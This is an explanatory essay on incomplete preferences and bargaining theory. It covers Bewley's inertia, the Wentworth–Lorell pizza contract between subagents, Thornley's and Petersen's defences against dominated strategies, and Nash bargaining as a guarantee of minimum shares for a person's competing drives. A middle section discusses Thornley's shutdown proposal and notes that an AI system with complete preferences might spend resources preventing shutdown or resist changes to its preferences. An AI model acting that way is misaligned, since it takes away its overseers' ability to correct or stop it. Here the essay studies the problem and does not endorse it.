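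Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, but doesn't claim that rationality requires it. Someone who moved to an option that was unranked against her status quo would be just as rational. He proves that in suitable conditions a person can follow a plan that shows inertia without passing up a better plan. This is a weak foundation for protecting a minority drive, because the protection comes entirely from inertia, which a person could abandon without being irrational.

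Inertia can also leave people worse off. In one of Bewley's examples, someone decides how much to borrow against a future income of either 3 or 5. She puts the probability of the low income between 1/6 and 1/3. There is also a small chance that someone will later offer her insurance, which pays two units if her income is low and costs one if it is high. If she ignores this chance, she may reasonably borrow 2. If the offer then comes, inertia leads her to refuse it, because the insurance is a bad deal when the probability of the low income is 1/6. But at every probability in her range, she would have done better to borrow slightly more at the start and plan to buy a little insurance if she could. She misses this gain because she compares each offer with the status quo as it arrives instead of planning ahead.

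### Two vetoes and a contract

When Wentworth described his committee in 2019, he thought there was nothing wrong with an agent that refuses to trade in either direction. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, persuaded him otherwise, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument. The authors, John and David, imagine sharing one pizza. Their utilities are:

| | David | John |
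|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Offers of other pizzas arrive at random, and John and David swap only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. Anchovy is therefore unranked against both mushroom and pepperoni, although pepperoni is ranked above mushroom. The small-improvement test is used to detect this pattern.

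Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 2 and John loses 1 from each swap of the first kind, while John gains 2 and David loses 1 from each swap of the second. If the two kinds are equally frequent, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom, and each of them gains 1 for every pizza replaced.

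The two swaps usually won't be equally frequent. Suppose only one offer is coming. With probability 0.2 they will have mushroom and the offer will be anchovy. With probability 0.6 they will have anchovy and the offer will be pepperoni. Otherwise the contract makes no difference. If both give up their vetoes, David expects to gain 0.4 from the first case and lose 0.6 from the second, so he won't sign.

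Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto for certain and David gives his up with probability 1/3. Each swap now happens with probability 0.2. The chance of ending with anchovy doesn't change, 0.2 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and John and David each expect to gain 0.2.

The same method works for any three options with this pattern. Raising the probability that John gives up his veto makes anchovy more frequent, and raising the probability that David gives up his makes it less frequent. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities leaves anchovy's frequency unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern "strongly incomplete". They show that without the pattern, the unranked options fall into groups that behave like ties, and a utility function fits the whole ranking. Only strongly incomplete preferences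 allow a gain of this kind, so agents have a reason to complete only those.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out that Harsanyi's theorem should apply to the completed preferences, which would make them a weighted sum. In the table, adding John's utility to *t* times David's gives pepperoni a score of 3 + 2*t*, anchovy 1 + 3*t* and mushroom 2 + *t*. If both give up their vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which fits any *t* between 1/2 and 2. If only John gives up his, pepperoni and anchovy both rank above mushroom but neither ranks above the other, which fits *t* = 2, where they tie. So the contract results in a weighted sum, which guarantees neither party a minimum utility.

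### After the draw

Both parties accept the contract because of what they expect before the random draw. Once the draw has settled whether David keeps his veto, their prospects differ:

| | Probability | David's expected change | John's expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John gives up his veto | 2/3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1/3 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Before the draw | | +0.2 | +0.2 |

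Whichever way the draw goes, one of them then expects to do worse than he would have without a contract, and depending on the offers, he may actually do worse. If David has given up his veto and they have anchovy, his favourite apart from sausage, he may have to accept pepperoni, his next choice. If John has given up his, he may lose mushroom and get anchovy, which he likes less than everything except plain cheese.

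A minority drive in John's position would agree to the contract freely and do well by the ex ante standard. But it would have a two-thirds chance of giving up its veto and getting nothing in return, and then the status quo would no longer protect it against a swap to anchovy. The veto guaranteed that the drive would not fall below the status quo, and the contract replaces that guarantee with a favourable gamble.

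The draw also happens only once, when they sign, and the result applies to every later offer. Over a hundred independent occasions like the one above, John would have a 2/3 chance of expecting to lose 20 in total and a 1/3 chance of expecting to gain 100. If they drew again for each offer instead, each would still expect to gain 20, but the chance of either ending up worse off would be only about 2 percent. A minority drive that is going to trade away its veto should therefore prefer many small draws to one large one.

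Randomisation doesn't settle the terms either. If John gives up his veto for certain, both expect to gain as long as David gives up his with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. Near 1/6 almost all of the gain goes to David, and near 2/3 almost all of it goes to John. Wentworth and Lorell's solution keeps the frequency of anchovy fixed, but the parties don't have to choose it, and Wentworth and Lorell note that a bargaining problem remains.

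### What the contract takes for granted

**Shared beliefs.** The parties must roughly agree on which offers are likely. Suppose David thinks that offers of pepperoni for anchovy are six times as likely as offers of anchovy for mushroom, while John thinks the two are equally likely. David will sign only if he is less than a third as likely as John to give up his veto. John will sign only if David is more than half as likely as John to do so. No probabilities satisfy both. With the utilities in the table, a deal is possible only if David's estimate of the ratio of the first kind of offer to the second is less than four times John's. Drives in one person share the same memories, but her forecasts may still depend on which drive is stronger when she makes them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that differing beliefs could also allow bets or insurance, which might make a deal possible after all.

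The contract assumes that the frequency of each offer is known. David's 1/3 depends on the probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. If the true chance of an anchovy offer is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same contract leaves him 0.1 worse off on average. The parties may also be able to influence the frequencies. If David has given up his veto, John gains 2 from every extra offer of pepperoni for anchovy. A dominant drive that controls which options come up could agree to fair terms and then bring about the offers that suit it.

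When they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David would want to take back the veto he gave up. Two traders could go to court to enforce their agreement, but a person's drives can't. Commenters added that contracts may cost too much to draw up, and that a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite shows why people with private information can't always make every worthwhile trade.

One commenter raised the issue of changes that can't be undone, such as an exchange in which one party dies. The comparable case for drives is a concession that eliminates the drive making it, so that drive can never benefit from the return trade. Wentworth accepted that the argument weakens if there is no chance of the return trade, because the agent is then merely indifferent about completing its preferences.

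John and David look far ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade, they judge each swap only by the pizza it immediately brings. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency but reply that it is realistic in some cases, such as when a designer or evolution shapes an agent's preferences in advance. Similarly, a person might make resolutions in January but decide what to do each evening by how she feels.

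Alternatively, the parties could look ahead when they trade as well. They would then value mushroom partly for what they could trade it for, and would want it more if many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. But those values change as the parties learn more and as time runs out, so the contract would have to specify a policy for responding to new information.

### Gaps that cannot be exploited

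Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences lead an agent to a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than another available strategy. This matters to some AI researchers because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down. A system without preferences about when it is shut down would have no reason to spend resources on preventing shutdown. The design works only if the system's preferences stay incomplete.

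Thornley argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. AI researchers often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. He examines the theorems they cite and finds that none proves this. The standard expected-utility theorems aren't about dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, which is, assumes complete preferences.

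The remaining arguments are about exploitative series of trades. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers one for each axiom, but his arguments for the three axioms besides completeness assume that completeness holds.

In the argument for completeness itself, someone has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap gives her something she considers worse than what she gives up, so she may make both and lose a dollar, but her preferences don't force her to. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she can take the album but can't then swap it for the egg minus a dollar. He shows that the policy never requires her to act against a preference if she can look ahead, knows which trades are coming, and has transitive strict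 preferences.

A committee with vetoes also avoids this loss, because it never trades away the egg. It fails in the opposite case, where the second swap leads to something better than the starting point. John and David refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy, even when they would next be offered pepperoni in exchange for the anchovy.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that this failure comes from one shortsighted rule for handling gaps. An agent that can foresee the second swap will make the first one and reach pepperoni without completing its preferences. An agent that can't foresee it never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change. He accepts that a farsighted designer might complete a shortsighted agent's preferences, but the designer would have to expect some series of trades more than others. If an agent that chooses A over B would miss an improved A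 in half of cases, and one that chooses B would miss an improved B in the other half, committing it to either gains nothing.

Wentworth replied that foresight isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which trades will come up. When John and David get an offer of anchovy for mushroom, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. He suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because their small decision trees gave most trades no chance of happening.

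Thornley answered by treating the first swap as a gamble. If the agent has a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni later, and would accept, then swapping mushroom for anchovy is an even gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. The agent may have no preference between this gamble and mushroom, in which case keeping mushroom isn't a mistake.

Another commenter found this hard to accept. The gamble never turns out worse than keeping mushroom, and half the time it turns out better, so surely the agent should prefer it. Thornley replied that the principle behind this objection leads to a cycle. Let A be a month of play and B a month of work, unranked against each other, and let a plus or minus sign mean one day more or less. Suppose one day is too little to close the gap. The principle then gives four rankings:

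- B is better than a coin toss between B− and A+, because B is better than B− and unranked against A+.
- That coin toss is better than A, because B− is unranked against A, and A+ is better.
- A is better than a coin toss between A− and B+, because A is better than A− and unranked against B+.
- That second coin toss is better than B, because A− is unranked against B, and B+ is better.

So B ends up better than itself. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues more generally that agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if they follow the related principle that one should never disprefer an option that never does worse. I think this answers the commenter's objection, though it doesn't remove the regret of someone who keeps mushroom and then sees the pepperoni offer arrive.

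Petersen (2023) formalises this defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, the agent sets aside any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan, then chooses any of the rest that isn't worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. He proves that such an agent never follows a dominated strategy, however large the decision tree and even when outcomes are uncertain.

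Petersen also asks whether repeated choices gradually force the agent to behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect he calls trammelling. He argues that this doesn't happen if the agent foresees the possible choices. If options appear that it had never considered, some trammelling can occur, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as jobs and journeys, and the agent can rank any two options within a class but none across classes. The agent then always remains free to choose either the best job or the best journey.

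This limit depends on sorting the options into such classes, which isn't possible for the pizzas. Plain cheese is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, but those two aren't comparable with each other. The woman's Saturdays have the same structure, because both drives prefer many plans to dithering but disagree about which plan is best. So the limit doesn't directly apply to drives that share a bad status quo.

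Wentworth replied to Petersen that the narrowing happens all at once. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that picking one of two unranked options doesn't show a preference for it, because the agent may pick the other when it faces the same choice again. His original article makes a related point with a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

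Petersen is right about what the mule prefers. For a minority drive, though, Wentworth's point matters more, because what the drive gets depends on the plan the person actually follows. If she picks twelve hours of work, the drive to play gains nothing from the fact that she could have picked four hours of play. Thornley's policy doesn't help play either, because it lets her turn down the dithering Saturday and take the twelve hours of work, which she doesn't consider worse. Both rules protect the whole person from exploitation, but they don't protect one of her drives from another.

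### Who has a reason to commit

This disagreement comes partly from the difference between a single agent with gaps in its preferences and a group of subagents with vetoes. John and David are separate parties, and each signs only if he expects to gain, so David insists on keeping his veto two times out of three.

A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences has no such reason to insist. It doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni, so it doesn't count a swap from one to the other as a loss, and it doesn't need to keep the frequency of anchovy fixed. With the probabilities used earlier, it could commit to making both swaps every time. This gains 1.0 on average by John's utilities and loses 0.2 by David's. Because the two utility functions rank the commitment and the agent's present policy differently, the agent doesn't rank them and may adopt the commitment, which David would have refused.

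Wentworth expects that a single agent would commit itself wherever subagents would trade, but he says he has never worked through the mathematics. Petersen replies that his results don't depend on subagents, and that an agent following his rule can't predictably do better, by its own preferences, by committing to something else. Another commenter argues that a single agent could still notice that its preferences divide into parts, and trade one part against another for the same reasons subagents would.

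Even if Petersen is right that the single agent has no reason to complete its preferences, it may also have no reason to keep them incomplete. Thornley concedes this in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* and calls it a serious limitation. An agent that prefers X to Y will resist a change that makes it prefer Y, because it would then choose something it now considers worse. But if X and Y are unranked, a new preference for X leads only to choices that the agent doesn't currently object to. Thornley mentions two possible remedies. One is Tim Williamson's argument that ranking two unranked options often leads to choices, among other options, that the agent now considers bad, though Thornley wasn't convinced by the short version of the argument. The other is to make the agent value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake.

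The woman's other preferences may therefore give her no reason to resist when her work drive starts to close the gap between work and play in its own favour. Inertia would stop this only if it applied to changes in her preferences as well as to her plans for Saturday. The play drive would then hold a veto over reflection, but could still trade that veto for a gamble.

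## Nash bargaining and the minimum share it guarantees

A veto keeps a minority drive from falling below the status quo, but neither a veto nor a contract like John and David's settles who gets the surplus. Bargaining theory offers rules for dividing it, and the best known comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash's rule guarantees every drive a definite fraction of what it could gain.

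### Multiplying the gains

A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible outcomes, each described by the utility it gives every drive, and a disagreement point, which is what the drives fall back on if they don't agree. The feasible set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. The woman can mix two plans for a Saturday by dividing her hours, and she can mix options that can't be divided by tossing a coin. At least one feasible outcome must also be better than disagreement for every drive.

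Write *u*ᵢ for the utility an outcome gives drive *i*, *d*ᵢ for the drive's utility at the disagreement point and *w*ᵢ for its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weighted Nash solution raises each gain *u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ to the power *w*ᵢ, multiplies the results, and picks the feasible outcome with the largest product. Taking logarithms, this is the same as maximising

*w*₁ ln(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + *w*₂ ln(*u*₂ − *d*₂) + …

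over the outcomes that leave no drive below its fallback.

If the disagreement point is the dithering Saturday, a choice still to be justified, each drive falls back on three hours. Suppose utility equals hours, work has weight 2/3, and *h* is the number of hours work gets. The weighted sum of log gains is then (2/3) ln(*h* − 3) + (1/3) ln(9 − *h*), which peaks at *h* = 7. Play gets five hours, its original three plus a third of the six she used to waste. With equal weights, each drive gets six hours.

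The weighted sum gave this risk-neutral play drive nothing. Nash's rule takes the logarithm of every gain, whatever the drives' attitudes to risk. The product of the gains is zero if any gain is zero, so no benefit to work can make up for leaving play with no gain.

The rule also changes the Sunday negotiation, in which the rest drive wants two hours of work and the work drive wants ten. Compared with a status quo of no work, working *x* hours, for *x* between 2 and 4, gains *x* for the work drive and 4 − *x* for the rest drive. With equal weights, the product of these gains is largest at 2 hours, the rest drive's ideal. If the work drive has three quarters of the weight, the weighted product is largest at 3 hours. The work drive gets 4 hours, as it did when it was the proposer, only if it has all the weight.

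### Nash's four axioms

Nash didn't start from the product. He set out four conditions for a fair bargain between two parties and proved that only one rule meets them:

- **Pareto optimality:** no feasible outcome is better for both parties than the one chosen.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same when the parties change places, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which outcome the rule picks.
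- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the rule didn't pick doesn't change its choice.

We can prove this by choosing units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1), which scale invariance allows. No feasible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product. So every feasible outcome that leaves neither party below its fallback lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). That outcome is still available after the infeasible parts are removed, so by the fourth axiom it remains the choice.

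These axioms give both parties the same weight. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped the symmetry axiom and found that the remaining rules each maximize a weighted product of the parties' gains. The axioms don't determine the weights, but some models of how people bargain do, and Anbarci and Sun (2012) review several in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*. If the parties alternate offers and each dislikes delay, the more patient one has the larger weight. An urgent drive such as fatigue would therefore have less weight because it can't wait. If the party making each offer is chosen at random, and a refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks, a party's weight is its probability of making the offer. A work drive that raises nine proposals out of ten would then have 90 percent of the weight.

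The order of offers matters less when delay reduces the surplus only slightly. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the shares for two equally patient parties who take turns proposing how to split a surplus. If each refusal halves its value, the party that proposes first gets two thirds. If each refusal reduces its value by only 1 percent, that party gets 50.25 percent.

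Anbarci and Sun also analyse a procedure in which a drive that claims too much can expect less. The work drive claims some of Saturday's six surplus hours, and the play drive replies with a counteroffer and a probability *p* that the talks continue. If the talks stop, both drives get their fallback. If they continue, work chooses between the counteroffer and *p* times its own claim. When work claims five hours, play's best reply is a counteroffer of three hours each with *p* = 0.6, so each expects only 1.8 hours. When work claims three, play has no reason to risk a breakdown, so work gets all three. This procedure leads to the equal-weight Nash solution, while multiplying work's claim by a power of *p* instead leads to the weighted solutions.

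### Exaggeration and caution

Under a weighted sum, a drive can gain by exaggerating its utilities, because larger numbers have the same effect as a larger weight. If a risk-neutral play drive with weight 1/3 triples its numbers, it gets the whole Saturday instead of none. Work could then respond by multiplying its own numbers by ten. Under the Nash product, tripling play's utilities triples its gain from every outcome. This adds the same constant, (1/3) ln 3, to the logarithm of every outcome's product, so the ranking doesn't change and play gains nothing by exaggerating.

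*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* models a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right as a group of bargaining parts, each favouring a different theory. If she instead maximises expected "choiceworthiness", a theory that she thinks is very unlikely can determine her decisions if it implies that the stakes are enormous. The paper finds bargaining somewhat less prone to this problem, but tentatively concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better overall.

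The shape of a drive's utility function still affects its share. Garrido-Merchán divides a pie between a risk-neutral party and one whose utility is the square root of its share, with nothing for either if they disagree. The equal-weight Nash solution gives the risk-neutral party two thirds. If a play drive had to divide a twelve-hour Saturday with a risk-neutral drive, it would get four hours with square-root utility and six if it were also risk-neutral. Risk aversion protected the play drive under the weighted sum, but here it reduces the drive's share by two hours. A drive could therefore gain by appearing less risk-averse than it is, or by overstating its fallback.

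### Proof of the minimum share

Let *g*ᵢ be drive *i*'s gain at the Nash solution, and *x*ᵢ its gain at some other feasible outcome that leaves no drive below its fallback. Because the feasible set is convex, the person can move a small fraction of the way from the Nash solution towards the other outcome. The sum of weighted logarithms then changes at the rate

*w*₁(*x*₁ − *g*₁)/*g*₁ + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *g*₂)/*g*₂ + …

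This rate can't be positive, since the Nash solution already maximises the sum. The weights add up to 1, so

*w*₁*x*₁/*g*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂/*g*₂ + … ≤ 1.

Now let the other outcome be drive *i*'s favourite, and call the drive's gain there *M*ᵢ. None of the terms is negative, so drive *i*'s own term can't exceed 1 either. That gives

*g*ᵢ ≥ *w*ᵢ*M*ᵢ.

A drive with weight *w* therefore gets at least the fraction *w* of its largest possible gain over the disagreement point.

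Economists call the inequality behind this result proportional fairness. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) applies it to people with unequal budgets, and notes that an outcome can't be proportionally fair if it leaves someone with zero utility. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) derives the equal-weight guarantee more directly. Suppose one of *N* parties has less than 1/*N* of the utility it would get from owning everything. Taking the same small percentage of everyone's holdings and giving it all to that party would raise the product of utilities, so the original division can't have been the Nash solution.

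On the Saturday with a dithering fallback, play can gain at most six hours, because work has to keep its three. Play's weight of 1/3 guarantees it two of those six hours, and it gets exactly two. When drives compete for every hour, the guaranteed minimum is also the most they can get. They do better when their interests overlap. For example, on the Sunday where rest has a quarter of the weight, it gains 1 out of a possible 2, twice its guaranteed 0.5.

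Anbarci and Sun describe the guarantee by comparing it with a lottery. The lottery makes one drive dictator for the day, with probabilities equal to the weights, and the dictator has to leave the others their fallback. Under the Nash solution, every drive does at least as well as it would on average in this lottery. For two parties, they prove that the weighted Nash solution is the only rule that provides this guarantee and also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

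So a drive with a weight of 1 percent is guaranteed an additional share of only 1 percent. In the example of the dithering Saturday, that adds less than four minutes to its three hours. Both the veto and the Nash solution protect those three hours regardless of weight, but the additional share shrinks with the weight, so a drive with very little weight depends almost entirely on its fallback.

Minority drives get a larger share when they want the same thing. Suppose work has weight 0.8, rest and play have 0.1 each, and the fallback is nothing. If a walk in the hills satisfies both rest and play, the Nash solution gives 2.4 of the twelve hours to walking, so each gets 20 percent of its best day. More generally, suppose a group of drives with total weight *W* prefers some other plan. A lottery that carries out that plan with probability *W*, and otherwise leaves everyone at the fallback, can't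 be better for every member of the group than the Nash solution. *Harm Ratio* (2024) gives the equal-weight version of this condition, which economists call the core, and shows that proportional fairness implies it.

The guarantee applies to expected utility. If the woman must either move abroad or stay, and each drive gains only from the option it favours, the Nash solution is a lottery. A drive with weight 1/3 then has a one-in-three chance of reaching its maximum utility and otherwise gains nothing, which meets the guarantee before the lottery is drawn. A guaranteed fraction of utility can also take a smaller fraction of time. When the weights are equal, the play drive with square-root utility is guaranteed half its maximum utility, but three hours out of twelve would be enough to provide that.

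### One play drive or five

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of agency, uses Nash bargaining to divide a person's time between saving the world and playing video games. The drive to save the world has weight 2/3 and the drive to play has weight 1/3. If the drives split the time by weight, saving gets two thirds of it. But the saving drive then proposes working only in circumstances where work does the most good, and playing in the others.

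To model this, Garrabrant supposes that the person might be in any of five equally likely worlds. An hour of work in world *i* does *i* times as much good as an hour in world 1. If the person spends a fraction *p*ᵢ of the time there on saving the world, the drives' gains are

- saving: *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅
- play: 5 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅).

Garrabrant also multiplies the saving drive's utility by an absurdly large number to reflect what is at stake, but the number drops out of the calculation.

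The Nash solution is all play in worlds 1 and 2 and all saving in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Saving gains 12 out of a possible 15, and play gains 2 out of a possible 5. From this allocation, each unit of time moved from play to saving in world *i* adds (2/3)(*i*/12), or *i*/18, to the weighted sum of logarithms and subtracts (1/3)(1/2), or 3/18. The move therefore raises the sum in worlds 4 and 5, lowers it in worlds 1 and 2, and leaves it unchanged in world 3. Play gets 40 percent of the time overall, more than its guaranteed third, but none in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

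Garrabrant thinks it is a mistake to treat play as one drive. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about every world in which that could happen, but someone who wants to play wants to do so in the world they are actually in. Games in world 1 do nothing for a person in world 5. Even before the person learns which world they are in, the play drive is better served by a moderate amount of play in each world than by a lot in two and none in the rest. So he replaces the single play drive with five, one for each world, each with weight 1/15 and a gain of 1 − *p*ᵢ.

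Saving's total gain is now 10. Moving time to saving in world *i* adds (2/3)(*i*/10), or *i*/15, and subtracts (1/15)/(1 − *p*ᵢ). The two are equal when *p*ᵢ = (*i* − 1)/*i*, so play keeps 1/*i* of the time. The last column below shows the result if the saving drive can't trade between worlds either, and each world has its own bargain.

| | Play's time with one play drive | With five play drives | With a separate bargain in each world |
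|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| World 2 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| World 3 | none | 33% | 33% |
| World 4 | none | 25% | 33% |
| World 5 | none | 20% | 33% |
| Average | 40% | 46% | 33% |
| Good done, out of 15 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

In world 5, play keeps 20 percent of the time, three times its guaranteed minimum of 1/15. The saving drive achieves a sixth less than it did before the play drive was divided. Compared with separate bargains, the five play drives get more time on average and the saving drive does just as much good, because more of the play happens in worlds where work matters little. However, the play drives in worlds 4 and 5 get less time than they would under separate bargains, and the arrangement assumes that the person would keep to it in every world.

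Eric Neyman, a researcher in theoretical computer science, liked the model but thought the example too mild. The best of Garrabrant's worlds offers only 1.7 times as much impact as the middle one, and Neyman expects the real spread to be far wider. He solved the problem for any distribution of impact. Let *r* be the saving drive's weight, *f* the impact of full-time work in a given world, and μ the average good done across all worlds under the bargain. Moving a little time to saving brings a benefit of *rf*/μ and costs (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*). Setting these equal gives

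*p* = max(0, 1 − *c*/*f*), where *c* = (1 − *r*)μ/*r*.

*c* depends on the solution because μ does, but Neyman proves that *c* lies between (1 − *r*) and (1 − *r*)/*r* times the average impact. With *r* = 2/3, that is between a third and a half of the average. In a world with less than a third of the average impact, the person only plays. In an average world, the person spends between 50 and 67 percent of the time saving. In a world with more than fifty times the average impact, the person spends less than 1 percent of the time playing.

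Suppose one world in a hundred offers 10,000 times as much impact as each of the others. Then *c* is about 50, and play gets all the time in ninety-nine worlds but only half a percent of it in the hundredth, or three and a half minutes of a twelve-hour Saturday. The minimum share doesn't prevent this, because a play drive confined to one world in a hundred has weight 1/300 and so is guaranteed only a third of a percent of the time in that world.

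Neyman was dissatisfied with this outcome because Garrabrant had wanted to support a reasonable balance between work and play. Neyman suggested that people don't know which kind of world they are in and could also bargain between the possibilities. Someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her impact is far above average, and a 25 percent chance that it is far below, might spend about 70 percent of her time on saving the world. He wasn't sure he accepted this extension.

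### Counting a drive twice

Garrabrant's play drives have the same total weight as the single drive they replace, but they get a different result because each has its own concern. A single play drive can accept no time in world 5 in return for extra time in world 1, but a drive that cares only about world 5 can't. Copies with identical concerns would not have changed the result, because two copies with weight 1/6 each would always have the same gain, and their factors would multiply to that gain to the power 1/3, as before.

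The result does change if a copy brings its own weight. Kalai shows that the weighted Nash solutions are exactly those that arise from equal-weight bargaining when some parties appear more than once. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) treats a party's weight the same way, as a whole number called its "clout". Giving work a weight of 2/3 and play a weight of 1/3 is equivalent to counting work twice and play once. If the woman counts play twice as well, the weights become equal, and play's share of the Saturday on which the fallback is dithering rises from five hours to six.

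A dominant drive can use the same method. Suppose she gives every drive on her list equal weight, and lists play once but splits her ambition into a wish for money, a wish for recognition and a wish to master her field. If the same hours of work satisfy all three, they act as one drive with three quarters of the weight, and play gets four and a half hours. As with pooling, the mathematics doesn't determine which list of drives is right. Nash's rule removes the incentive to exaggerate a drive's intensity, but a drive can still gain by appearing on the list under several names.

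She could prevent this by fixing the total weights of work and play before dividing either, but she would still have to decide how finely to divide each. If she treats play as a single drive, it may lose out entirely in some worlds, or for whole years of her life. If she divides it into very small parts, each part is guaranteed a share, but only in proportion to its tiny weight.

### Equal fractions and equal gains

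Other bargaining rules besides Nash's also assure a minimum share. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed one that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. The egalitarian solution instead gives both parties equal gains, in whatever units their utilities use.

Suppose the woman is choosing where to live and can divide the year among several places. Compared with her present arrangement, a flat beside her office would add ten hours a week for work and none for play. A house in a market town would add eight for work and seven for play, and a cottage by the sea would add none for work and twelve for play. The two drives have equal weight, and every hour counts equally for the drive that gains it. Then a second flat beside the office becomes available, this one next to a tennis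 court, and it would add ten hours for work and six for play.

| | Work and play before the second flat | Work and play after |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 8 and 7 | 10 and 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.6 and 7.9 | 6.7 and 8 |
| Egalitarian | 7.4 and 7.4 | 7.5 and 7.5 |

With the second flat, she can have more play than before for almost any given amount of work, and never less. Even so, the Nash solution gives play one hour less, because the two extra hours for work raise the product by more than the lost hour of play lowers it. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to this and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom that rules it out.

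The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is open to a different kind of manipulation. On a twelve-hour Saturday where neither drive gets any time if they fail to agree, both rules give each drive six hours. If the work drive keeps plans with more than eight hours of play from being considered, the Nash solution stays at six hours each. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts play's share to 4.8 hours, because play's largest possible gain is now eight hours. Nash's fourth axiom is therefore useful when a dominant drive controls which plans the person considers.

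Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, notes that both of these solutions guarantee each of two parties at least half of its largest possible gain, while the egalitarian solution doesn't. The egalitarian result depends on the units used to measure gains. If the play drive counts half-hours instead of hours, its numbers double, and before the second flat comes up the egalitarian rule gives it only about 4.4 hours a week, well below half of its possible twelve. Under this rule, a drive gets less if it exaggerates its gains and more if it understates them.

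Each of these solutions departs from the expected-utility axioms that lead to Harsanyi's weighted sum. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice is always ranked first by some group preference that satisfies those axioms. Suppose two drives want a prize that only one can have. Giving it outright to either drive makes the Nash product zero, while tossing a coin for it makes the product positive, so the rule strictly prefers the lottery to both of its outcomes, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. The paper's proposal keeps the axioms by setting each party's worst available option to 0 and its best to 1, then adding the utilities. This also stops a drive from gaining by exaggeration, but two risk-neutral drives dividing a Saturday would score 1 in total however they divided it, so neither would be guaranteed any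 of the day.

### Finding more to bargain over

So far we have assumed that the drives know what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, consider what happens when they don't. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and expect to fight over it or cut it in half. On reflection, the arborist realises she wants the seeds and the baker realises he wants the rind, so each can have everything that matters to them.

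London and Mohseni call this value refinement. An agent distinguishes several ways of carrying out an option it had treated as a single thing, and works out how much it values each. They assume the agent doesn't expect the option to turn out better or worse on average. Refinement still helps, because the agent can choose the best version instead of accepting a mixture. If the woman values a free evening at 6, then discovers that she values an evening with friends at 8 and one watching television at 4, she can choose the evening with friends. Sometimes an agent finds a version that is better by every value it holds, so it doesn't need an exchange rate between those values.

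In the bargaining model, two parties with equal weight first divide a single resource, then discover that it has two parts. If they value the parts in different proportions, both can improve on an even split by trading away a little of the part they value relatively less. At the extreme, each cares only about a different part, and both can go from half of what they want to all of it. The more their relative valuations differ, the more they can gain from such trades.

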